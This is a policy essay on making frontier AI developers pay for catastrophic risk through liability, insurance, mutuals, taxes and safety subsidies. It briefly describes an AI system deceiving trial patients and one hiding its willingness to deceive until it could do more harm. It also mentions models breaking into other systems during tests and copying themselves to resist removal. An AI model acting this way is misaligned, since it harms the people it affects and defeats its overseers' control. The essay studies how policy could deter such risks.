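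A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims bring claims based on fault, including claims against companies that only used AI. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI system did. The European Commission said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year. Companies harmed by AI therefore still depend on the differing laws of the 27 member states.

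### Useful development and small companies

In response to the worry that strict liability would deter innovation, Weil argues that it stops a release only when the expected harm is close to the benefits, which is when society should want caution. The argument holds if the developer collects most of the benefits. If the developer collects only a small part, as with published research, courts could reduce the damages, which would follow from Choi and colleagues' model, or the state could subsidise the benefit.

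Evidence from medicine suggests that liability can discourage innovation, but that the effect depends on who pays. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a surge of lawsuits around 1990 against American makers of plastics used in medical implants. Inventors of implants filed far fewer patents afterwards, although the plastics makers' own patenting hardly changed. The suppliers sold only small amounts of plastic for implants, so they had little to gain compared with what they could lose in court. In another study, Galasso and Luo found that patents for medical devices fell when American states limited doctors' liability, apparently because doctors had less need of safer equipment. Liability for AI could likewise lead developers to withdraw from risky fields such as medical advice while increasing demand for safety tools.

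Large companies can bear lawsuits more easily than start-ups. A $20 million legal defence would cost Anthropic about 0.1% of half a year's revenue, but it could close a start-up that had done nothing wrong. However, a start-up with $50 million can lose no more than that, even if its model does $1 billion of harm, so damages deter it less than a rich rival. Exempting small developers would widen this gap in deterrence. Limiting strict liability to models above a capability threshold would protect most start-ups without exempting any company whose models are as dangerous as the leaders'.

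## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. If a company worth $200 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, a court can take everything it owns and still leave the victims with four fifths of the loss. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It would probably pay less than a fifth, because its shares would lose much of their value after the disaster, and it would pay nothing if no courts survived.

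Suppose this developer has a 0.1% chance of causing the $1 trillion harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, as in the earlier example, and every $50 million spent on safety again halves it. A developer that bore the whole loss would spend on safety until the expected loss fell to $72 million. This developer can lose only a fifth of the $1 trillion, so it spends just $74 million on safety and leaves an expected loss of $361 million, five times as much. Even strict liability therefore fails to close the gap for the largest harms.

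The incentive is even weaker for measures that limit the size of a disaster. Suppose a faster way to shut down every copy of a model would cut the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion. Victims would be much better off, but the developer would lose its $200 billion either way, so it would have no financial reason to build the system.

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thought a $20 billion bill was very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could plausibly bankrupt many start-ups. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was then about $2 billion a year. It took in eight times that in the first half of 2026, so it could now probably survive such a bill. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125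 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A developer worth more than $1 trillion might be able to pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, but no developer could pay for harm on the scale of the pandemic.

### How much liability would stop a race

Tan calculated how large a developer's liability must be before waiting becomes worthwhile. In Tan's two-player model, each player's loss from a catastrophe, D, cancels out of the choice between leading and following, but a private liability P, which only the leader pays, does not. With q again standing for the chance that the AI is safe, W for its value and I for the cost of the investment, leading is better than following in a winner-takes-all race when

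qW − I ≥ (1 − q)P

The two players together lose 2D in a catastrophe, so deployment benefits them jointly only when qW − I ≥ 2(1 − q)D. The leader's condition matches the joint one if P = 2D, which Tan calls the double liability rule.

Suppose the AI is worth $1 trillion, costs $100 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $2 trillion. The expected gain from deploying is $700 billion and the expected joint loss is $800 billion, so nobody should deploy. A leader that is liable for $2 trillion expects to pay $400 billion and deploys anyway. It holds back only if its liability exceeds $3.5 trillion, and Tan's rule would set that liability at $4 trillion. A leader with only $200 billion to lose expects to pay $40 billion, which hardly affects its decision. The rule counts only the two players' losses, and adding outsiders' losses would raise the figure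 further.

The December 2025 draft of Tan's *The Suicide Region* gave a different formula, in which the required liability falls to zero if the winner takes everything. That cannot be right, because a leader that owes nothing has a strong incentive to race. Tan replaced the formula in May 2026.

Tan would make the leader deposit the money before deployment, for example in an escrow account, so that nobody has to collect it from a ruined company. The leader would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This lowers the required sum more than Tan acknowledges. The formula assumes that the leader pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance in the example. If the leader is certain to forfeit the deposit, $800 billion deters it as much as a $4 trillion liability would. That is still far more than a developer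 could set aside. The deposit also becomes a fine for deploying without a certificate, so how well it works depends on the certifier's judgement.

Tan accepts that nobody could deposit 2D but argues that liability should still move toward it, because any increase raises the prize a leader needs before it will deploy. A large enough prize still outweighs any deposit a developer can afford, so Tan would also give the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be 44% in this example.

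### Charging for near misses

A court cannot collect damages after the worst catastrophes, but it can after a smaller accident that might have become one. Weil proposes using these near misses to make developers pay for the catastrophic risks they take. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

Without a charge, near misses may do little to slow a race. In Tan's model, they raise each player's estimate of D, the loss from a catastrophe, which cancels out as before. They can speed up the race when each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a developer thinks its AI is five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, and a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion, winning the race gains it an extra $50 billion in expected value. A near miss that doubles its estimate of the loss doubles this gain.

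Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives some, who fall ill and sue. A more patient system might have hidden its willingness to deceive until it could do far more damage, and the people who deployed this one could not have known which kind they had. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one plaintiff would receive:

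S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected harm for which no court could collect, as it stood when the developer trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average for all the injuries that courts could compensate.

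Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the deployment carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, so that N is $80 billion. Suppose also that the expected injuries total $100 million, and that one patient suffers $1 million of injuries that are as closely tied to the catastrophic risk as the average injury. She would receive 1% of N, or $800 million, which is 800 times her loss. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so American courts probably could not apply the formula as it stands.

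Juries would also struggle to estimate N. Weil suggests that expert testers list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that the system would do it if capable. But if one expert puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at one in 100,000, the total bill is $80 billion under the first estimate and $800 billion under the second.

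The proposal also needs near misses to be common. If a catastrophe would do $200 trillion of harm and there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, a charge of $200 billion per near miss covers the expected harm. With only ten near misses, the same charge covers a catastrophe of no more than $2 trillion. Covering the harm from extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would require 400,000 near misses. Punitive damages therefore work much better for catastrophes that cost trillions than for extinction, the danger that most concerns Weil.

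The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence that small failures come before large ones. A court would have to decide whether the same faults could have led to a catastrophe. That is doubtful when the fault was a test machine with an open internet connection. Other dangers may give no warning. A terrorist who uses a model to make a biological weapon may succeed on the first attempt, and a system able to hide its aims would avoid minor offences. Weil accepts that governments may need to approve models before release if near misses are unlikely.

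Developers could also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe, as Weil conceded in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The ratio EP/EA is meant to discourage this by increasing damages for injuries that share a cause with the catastrophic risk. But if a developer eliminates every small accident, nobody can sue, and it pays no punitive damages however large N is.

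### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a developer pay now for harm it might cause later. Take a start-up with $50 million whose model has a 2% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. The start-up can lose no more than its $50 million, so its expected loss is only $1 million, and a $5 million safety measure that halves the chance of harm would save it just $500,000. If the law requires it to insure against the full harm, it must pay a premium of at least $20 million. An insurer that can check the safety measure will lower the premium by about $10 million, so the start-up will now buy the measure.

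Insurers must check on the developers they cover, because a developer with insurance no longer pays for most of the harm and has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can limit it by inspecting their customers, setting conditions and making them pay part of each loss. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers who inspect power stations, and their findings affect the premium, according to Trout.

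Developers can buy far less insurance than a catastrophe could cost. Trout estimates that no company can get more than about $20 billion of cover, or 2% of a $1 trillion harm. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of capital, which also has to support their policies on homes, cars and businesses. Insurance therefore cannot pay for the largest harms, and the main reason to require developers to buy it is the inspections that come with it.

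Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement that applies only to the leading developers. Their policies would have to cover specified catastrophes up to at least $2 billion, and they could not buy them from captives, which are insurers that the developers own. Trout expects a broad requirement of about $100 million to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would use their captives. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's notice of his February 2026 talk.

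Meanwhile, insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One removes coverage for injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) describes a broader exclusion that the insurer Berkley labels "absolute". Some insurers may instead cover AI for an extra premium, a lawyer told Carrier Management (2026).

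Many older insurance policies cover AI harms only because they do not mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report by insurers and researchers, concludes that most of the risk insurers now carry from AI agents is of this kind, and that they charge nothing for it. Policies that exclude AI harms at least make the risk visible, but they leave customers without cover for it and set no premium that would reward a safer model.

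Insurers have good reason to hesitate. They price house fire cover by counting past fires, but no frontier developer has yet caused a catastrophe. Suppose five developers each operate for six years without causing one. Even if each had a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be a 5% chance that none of them did over that period. The record is therefore consistent with a fair annual premium anywhere from almost nothing to $190 million for $2 billion of cover.

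Waiting for more loss data helps less than usual. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so last year's losses come from much weaker systems. AI losses are also more likely than house fires to occur together, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. A flaw in one model could produce thousands of claims at once.

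Trout and colleagues want insurers to set prices by testing AI systems, much as cyber insurers can use staged break-ins. This could work for everyday mistakes, such as a chatbot promising refunds it should not, because insurers can soon compare test results with claims, but they cannot do this for catastrophes. Trout found that insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the pandemic.

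Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover catastrophic AI risks, to exclude much of the danger, or to charge more than 10% of the cover each year. On $2 billion of cover, the premium would be more than $200 million a year. Anthropic took in $200 million about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026, so a premium of that size would hardly slow a leading developer. But if the law forbade developers to operate without insurance, a refusal would slow them, and insurers would in effect decide who may build frontier models.

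### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, which now covers roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. If the damage is greater, all operators contribute to a pool of about $13 billion, according to Trout and colleagues. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, and any further compensation depends on the government. No American accident has yet required money from the pool.

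European countries also combine layers of cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists at least €700 million from private insurers, €500 million from the state and €300 million from a group of states. The paper warns that people may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident", which is harder to settle than what counts as a release of radiation.

These arrangements guarantee victims some money quickly, but they would do little to deter a $1 trillion harm. The two American layers would cover about 1.4% of it. Without a cap, a developer worth $200 billion could pay up to a fifth. Weil argues that the cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, and that regulators know how to make reactors safe but not frontier models. Preventing nuclear accidents depends heavily on inspections by regulators and insurers, so copying the cap without the inspections would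 give AI developers less reason to be careful than they have now.

Trout and colleagues defend a government layer on the grounds that the state would have to help after a disaster anyway. By promising help in advance, it can demand security measures and payments in return. If it demands nothing in return, it subsidises the risk. There is some evidence that the federal scheme for terrorism insurance has made its customers less careful. Trout proposes that the state charge each developer a premium that reflects its risk. For uninsurable disasters, the premium would work as a tax.

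### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability: if a frontier developer became insolvent, the others would cover whatever it could not pay. The proposal is based on state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which officials would estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

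Suppose there are five developers, each worth $200 billion, and one causes a $1 trillion harm. Under Friedman's scheme, all five lose everything and the victims receive full compensation. The developer that caused the harm still loses only $200 billion, so it has no more incentive to be careful than under ordinary liability. Any improvement must come from its rivals, which now have a reason to prevent the disaster, whereas under ordinary liability they might profit from the developer's collapse by taking over its customers.

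A safety measure that costs $600 million and lowers the chance of the harm by 0.1 percentage points would save each of the five developers $200 million in expected losses. The developer that needs the measure would not buy it alone, but its four rivals could each contribute a little over $100 million and still save more than they paid. Four companies can agree on such a payment far more easily than millions of victims can.

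Each rival would still prefer the others to pay, and to cover the cost of monitoring too. Developers could solve this by forming a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) with its own inspectors and compulsory fees. Nuclear operators and large American law firms already have mutuals. A mutual's inspectors may also get better access, because a developer will not readily open its models to a competitor's staff.

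Sharing the cost could make a developer more reckless if it expected its rivals to rescue it. Friedman would therefore normally make rivals pay only after the developer had spent everything it had. An exception might be sensible if bankruptcy would pass dangerous models to a less careful owner. The rivals could then lend the developer the money.

The burden on careful developers is harder to justify. Because computing power and revenue measure only a developer's size, a cautious developer would owe as much as a reckless one of the same size. It could also go bankrupt because of a disaster it did nothing to cause, and that risk would reduce the value of its own precautions. State guaranty associations limit this danger by capping what each insurer pays in a year. A cap of 10% of each developer's value would let the four rivals survive, but the victims would receive only $280 billion of the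 $1 trillion.

Developers that monitor one another also learn about each other's plans. They could use safety agreements to delay products that threaten their profits or to set requirements that newcomers cannot afford. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law, but a broad exemption would make such abuses harder to stop.

Developers that share the cost of compensating victims have a common interest in defeating victims' claims. Trout points out that under negligence, courts tend to judge a company by the normal practice of its industry, so a single insurer for the whole industry can save money by keeping standards low. A mutual of AI developers would have the same incentive to keep standards low. Strict liability would remove it, because developers would owe compensation whatever standard they had set.

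## Taxes and subsidies

A tax can deter a developer that could never pay for the harm it might cause, because the developer pays the tax while it still has money. A Pigouvian tax equals the external cost of one more unit of an activity. In the earlier example, a developer worth $200 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, of which outsiders bear $800 million. If the state charged the developer $800 million before the release, the developer would bear the full expected cost, and it could afford the tax.

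The effect on safety depends on whether the tax falls when the developer takes more care. If officials recalculate the tax after every safety measure, the developer spends $190 million on safety instead of $74 million, and the expected loss falls to $72 million. If they charge a flat $800 million for any release, the developer still spends $74 million, and the tax affects only whether it releases the model.

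Officials need to know how large and how likely the harm is, and how much each precaution reduces it. A tax on a factory's sulphur emissions requires less knowledge, because a meter can count the tons and each ton does similar harm. The danger from AI can't be counted in this way, so officials would have to tax something they can count and hope that it rises and falls with the danger.

### What to tax

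| Tax base | Ease of measurement | Link to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or profit | Already in the accounts | Weak |
| Tokens sold | Cloud companies could count them | Weak, and absent for models still in testing |
| Computing power for training | Fairly easy | Moderate, but weakening |
| Computing power for all research | Harder, because safety research uses the same chips | Moderate; closer to speed than to harm |
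| Assessed risk | Depends on evaluators' judgement | Closest |

Revenue is the easiest base to tax, but a careless developer can earn as much as a careful one and so owe as much tax. A profit tax has a further weakness in a race. A 20% tax would reduce both what a developer gains by moving faster and what it loses in a catastrophe by a fifth. Developers in Gan's model weigh that gain against that loss, so the tax would not change their speed.

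Most of the American proposals that Faivre and Cen describe aim to share the gains from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which at least gives the centres a reason to save power. None of these measures would charge a developer more for a more dangerous model.

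Taxes have a political advantage. Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. A tax might therefore pass where a safety law would fail, although it would still need the president's signature. Faivre and Cen add that tax offices already know how to audit companies, and that the revenue could pay for the inspectors that other AI rules require.

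Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually bill business customers by the token. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, the government would collect 10 cents on a $1 bill. The cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's token count from outside. If that failed, it would assume average use for that type of model and, as a last resort, inspect the model's internal workings. Rates would have to vary because the same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different languages and models.

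Irwin and colleagues designed this tax to replace revenue that governments lose when AI displaces workers, and it would work much less well as a tax on danger. Millions of tokens of recipes and homework help do no harm to strangers, while a criminal might plan an attack on a hospital for $20 and pay $2 in tax. The proposal also exempts sales to businesses that use AI to produce other goods or services. A developer's own tests involve no sale, so developers would have owed no tax on the tests in which models broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

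### Why computing power is a weakening guide

A tax on the computing power used to train models would fall on development, before anyone buys the result. Irwin and colleagues think such a tax would be as easy to audit as a token tax but much more likely to hold back innovation. That effect may be an advantage for a government that wants to slow a dangerous race. The tax would work well if models that took more computing power to train were reliably more dangerous.

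The number of operations used in training is becoming a less reliable measure of a model's capabilities. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A tax that started at 10^26 operations would not have applied to those models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributed the gains largely to algorithms that get more capability from the same computing power. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. A reply there noted that because the disclosure covered only "most" models, Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more operations.

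Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and a developer pays $90 million in tax on a model. A rival that builds an equally dangerous model a year later pays $30 million, and one that builds it two years later pays $10 million. Officials could triple the rate every year, but they would have to know how fast algorithms were improving, and developers improve theirs at different speeds. The tax also gives developers another reason to look for more efficient algorithms, which make the tax less effective.

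Other technical measures have the same weakness. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan's data show that this measure can miss differences in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks; a tax on pretraining loss would have the same effect.

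A tax on all the computing power a developer uses for research would be harder to avoid, because researchers need computing power to find out which new algorithms work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, if a tax led a developer to halve its research computing but keep the same research staff and AI assistants, progress would slow by about 27%. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens the case for taxing single training runs more than the case for taxing research as a whole. But the broader tax would also fall on safety research, and exempting that research would give developers a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

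The remaining option is to tax assessed risk. Anthropic proposes to base limits on what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI already does. Independent evaluators inside each developer would check the results. Officials could use the same tests to set a tax, which would fall when a developer made its model safer. Test results are hard to convert into dollars, however. A test may show that a model can find weaknesses in a power company's computers, but not whether the expected harm is $10 million or $10 billion. A developer taxed on each dangerous ability the evaluators find would also have a reason to hide some of those abilities.

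### What a tax on speed would cost

Even a tax equal to the harm would not remove the contest effect. Gan's race condition can be used to calculate how large a tax would have to be to remove it. The tax calculation here is not Gan's own, but it uses the model's numbers: three developers (N), a monthly discount rate (r) of 0.25%, a head-start factor (k) of 0.075 and a prize worth half of the industry's final value (p).

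A month of haste brings a developer r + k(N − 1)p/N, or 2.75% of its expected stake (what it expects its business to be worth at the end), and costs it V/N, its share of the added hazard V. At the common-rule speed, where V equals r, each developer's net gain from another month of haste is still

r + k(N − 1)p/N − r/N = r(1 − 1/N) + k(N − 1)p/N

With Gan's numbers, this is 0.17% + 2.5%, or about 2.7% of the stake. A tax of that size on each month of acceleration would remove the gain. For a developer worth $1.5 trillion, the tax would be $40 billion per month of acceleration, or about seven months of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Only the 0.17% covers danger to rivals, and the other 2.5% cancels the contest effect, so a tax based on harm alone would be far too low to remove the gain.

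A smaller tax would still help. With a tax of t, developers stop speeding up where V = N(2.75% − t). Matching those values of V to Gan's results gives this table:

| Tax per month of acceleration (share of stake) | V at which developers stop | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25% | 18 months | 75% |
| 1.25% | 4.5% | 29 months | 49% |
| 1.83% | 2.75% | 37 months | 33% |
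| 2.50% | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.67% | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

The right rate depends heavily on untested assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the same calculation would give a tax of about 0.5% of the stake, less than a fifth as much. Counting the public's gains and losses, which the model leaves out, could also change the rate. Safety effort is constant in the model, so a fast, careful developer would pay as much as a fast, careless one. Developers abroad that did not pay the tax would have no reason to slow down.

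Choosing what to tax is also a problem. To charge for a month of acceleration, officials must know when the developer would have reached the same point without it, and every developer would claim that it had always planned to get there early. In practice, officials would have to tax research computing as a proxy for speed.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a tax can work when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Their model has one developer, many identical households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it decides whether to sell the AI to everyone or withdraw it, based on what it has learned about the harm.

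Users pay a price, u, equal to the full benefit they expect, after subtracting any harm to themselves. Each user also causes an expected harm, h, to every household. If there are M households, and the developer suffers x times as much as one of them, with x equal to 0 or 1, a full release pays for the developer when

u ≥ x·h

but benefits society only when

u ≥ (M + x)·h

The developer therefore releases some AI systems that do more harm than good. It also tests too rarely and, when it does test, exposes too many people.

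If everyone agreed about h, the state could correct all of this by charging the developer for the harm after it happened. Suppose instead that each user pays $100, and the regulator expects each user to do $150 of harm to society, but the developer expects $60. The developer expects to owe $60 per user, so it goes ahead, although the regulator expects society to lose $50 on every user. Liability has the same weakness when a developer misjudges the danger.

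An advance tax based on the regulator's own estimate would be $150, which would stop the release whatever the developer believed. But it would not stop an optimistic developer from testing on too many people. A test can be worth running even at an expected loss of $50 per user, because good results would allow a full release later. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it overvalues the test and recruits too many users. In the model, a larger test is more likely to reveal the harm, but each additional user raises that chance by less. If the chance rises with the square root of the number of users, a developer that values the information 50% more highly than the regulator does, relative to its cost, will run a test 2.25 times as large as the regulator would choose.

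The regulator could offset this by charging optimistic developers more, but it cannot observe what a developer believes. If it asked, every developer would claim to be pessimistic to pay less. A single rate can be right only on average, so some tests would be too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule instead:

1. The regulator allows a full release if the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise sets a maximum number of test users.
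2. After the test, it approves the AI for general release or orders its withdrawal, depending on the results.

In the model, this achieves the best possible result without anyone knowing the developer's beliefs. Every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants at least as many test users as the rule allows and recruits exactly that number. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a developer voluntarily choosing such a test.

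The paper's case against taxes applies only to a uniform charge per user. In the second period, the best such tax is either zero or the entire price, which is equivalent to approving the product or banning it. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax could match their two-stage rule if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users. The two-stage rule requires almost all the information that a tax would, including the benefits, the expected harm and how much a test is likely to reveal. It is also based on the regulator's beliefs, so it can hold back a useful product if the developer's optimism is justified.

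For frontier AI, the bigger concern is that harm in this model comes only from users. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a limit on the number of customers would not have prevented that. The second stage also depends on being able to withdraw the AI. If a release is irreversible, the best rule in the model is to approve or forbid it at the start.

### Limited liability and the choice of what to build

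An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave more attention to developers that cannot pay for all the harm they do. In that version, a tax charged after the harm occurs fails even when everyone holds the same beliefs, because the tax cannot exceed the developer's revenue. For example, suppose an AI sells for $100 and has a 10% chance of doing $2,000 of harm per user. The expected harm is $200, twice the price, so the AI should not be released. But the developer has only a 10% chance of losing its $100 of revenue, so it expects to pay $10 and releases the AI.

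An advance tax solves this problem. The full tax would be $200, but even a tax limited to $100 takes all the revenue, so the developer gains nothing from releasing the AI. The limit matters only when the AI should stay off the market anyway. In the 2026 version, however, advance taxes with limited liability lead to the right decision in the second period but not in the first. This is probably because a worthwhile test can do more expected harm than it earns, so the limit makes the tax on testing too low.

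The earlier version also lets the developer choose how far to go beyond existing technology, and a bigger step brings more uncertainty about harm. Testing and approval then no longer achieve the best result, because a developer can build something riskier than society would choose, knowing that the regulator will approve it if the test goes well. Nobody would believe a threat to reject everything except the ideal design, because once the developer has spent the money, rejecting a product whose benefits exceed its harm would only make society worse off.

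The 2026 version leaves out the choice of how far and how fast to advance, which is the most important decision in a race. This omission helps explain why its two-stage rule works perfectly. Approval can stop a dangerous model after a developer has built it, but a price on research could influence which models developers try to build. The two instruments therefore complement each other better than the 2026 paper's comparison suggests.

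### Choosing between a price and a limit

Officials who know exactly what speed is worth to developers can get the same result from a tax or a limit. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, explains which is better when they don't know. A tax fixes the price and leaves the amount of activity uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount and leaves its cost uncertain. A limit is better if, as activity increases, the harm from each additional unit rises more steeply than the developer's gain from it falls. A tax is better in the opposite case.

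Suppose a developer is deciding how many risky training runs to carry out. Officials think the gain from a further run starts at $100 million and falls by $5 million with each run, while the harm starts at zero and rises by $20 million with each run. Gain and harm are equal, at $80 million, after four runs, so officials can set either a tax of $80 million per run or a limit of four runs.

Now suppose each run is worth $10 million more to the developer than officials thought. The best number of runs is 4.4, but under the tax the developer carries out six, and society loses $32 million compared with the best result. Under the limit the developer carries out four, and the loss is $2 million. If each run is worth $10 million less than officials thought, the losses are the same, but the developer carries out too few runs under the tax.

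In symbols, let b be the rate at which the harm from a further unit rises, c the rate at which the developer's gain from a further unit falls, and σ² the variance of the officials' error about that gain. The average advantage of a tax over a limit is

σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

In the example, this is 100 × (5 − 20)/(2 × 25), or −$30 million, which is the difference between the two losses. If the slopes were swapped, the tax would be better than the limit by about $2 million. When officials are wrong only about the harm, a tax and a limit do equally badly, because the developer's response doesn't depend on the true harm.

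Some AI dangers may rise steeply past a threshold, for example when a model first becomes able to copy itself onto other computers and resist removal. A small error in the tax could then push a developer past the threshold, so under the rule a limit set safely below it is better. Gan's model supports a limit for another reason. The gain from a month of haste is 2.75% of the stake at any speed, so a misjudged tax can produce a very different speed. If a head start counts for 10% more than officials believe, a tax of 2.67% leaves developers at a V of 1% instead of 0.25%, and the chance of catastrophe is above 12% instead of 6%. If it counts for 10% less, they slow down well past the point where further delay is worthwhile.

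The argument for a limit is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. For example, a $1 trillion disaster might happen once a capability score passes some critical level. If officials know that the level is 100, they know that going from 98 to 99 is harmless and going from 100 to 101 causes the disaster. If the level is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, each point in that range adds 1% to the chance of disaster, as estimated at the outset, or $10 billion of expected harm. Because this amount is the same for every point, a constant tax per point fits it well. Testing can show where the danger begins, and the expected harm is then concentrated at that level again. Officials might therefore start with a tax and add a limit as they learn more. A tax rate that jumped at the threshold would have much the same effect as a limit.

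### Paying for safety

Subsidies avoid some of the resistance to taxes. *Racing to Safety*, an article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel in the *SMU Law Review*, mainly argues that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so they would not cause American developers to fall behind foreign rivals. The article estimates that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. It proposes a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

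A credit reduces what a developer pays for safety work. The developer in the first example bears a tenth of a $1 billion expected loss, which halves with every $50 million of safety spending. Without a credit, it spends $24 million, leaving an expected loss of $721 million. A 20% credit raises its spending to $40 million and lowers the remaining loss to $577 million. The credit costs the state $8 million. More than half of that pays for work the developer would have done anyway, but the credit is still well worth its cost because it cuts the expected loss by $144 million. The credit would have to cover 90% of the cost of safety work to raise spending to the ideal $190 million.

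The state would have to decide what counts as safety research. With a 20% credit, a developer could collect $20 million by relabeling $100 million of ordinary product testing, without making anyone safer. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is harder to classify, because it can reduce accidents but also make the model more useful to criminals. Taking benefits back from unsafe developers would discourage abuse only if someone could identify them.

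A credit also pays for staff and chips but not for customers lost while the tests run. Racing developers may also use better safety research to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Losing about a quarter of the improvement weakens the case for subsidies but does not defeat it.

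The amounts could reasonably be very large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death from the coronavirus. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year for each American. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, so it justifies spending only to the extent that the money reduces the risk.

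### When cheaper computing power helps

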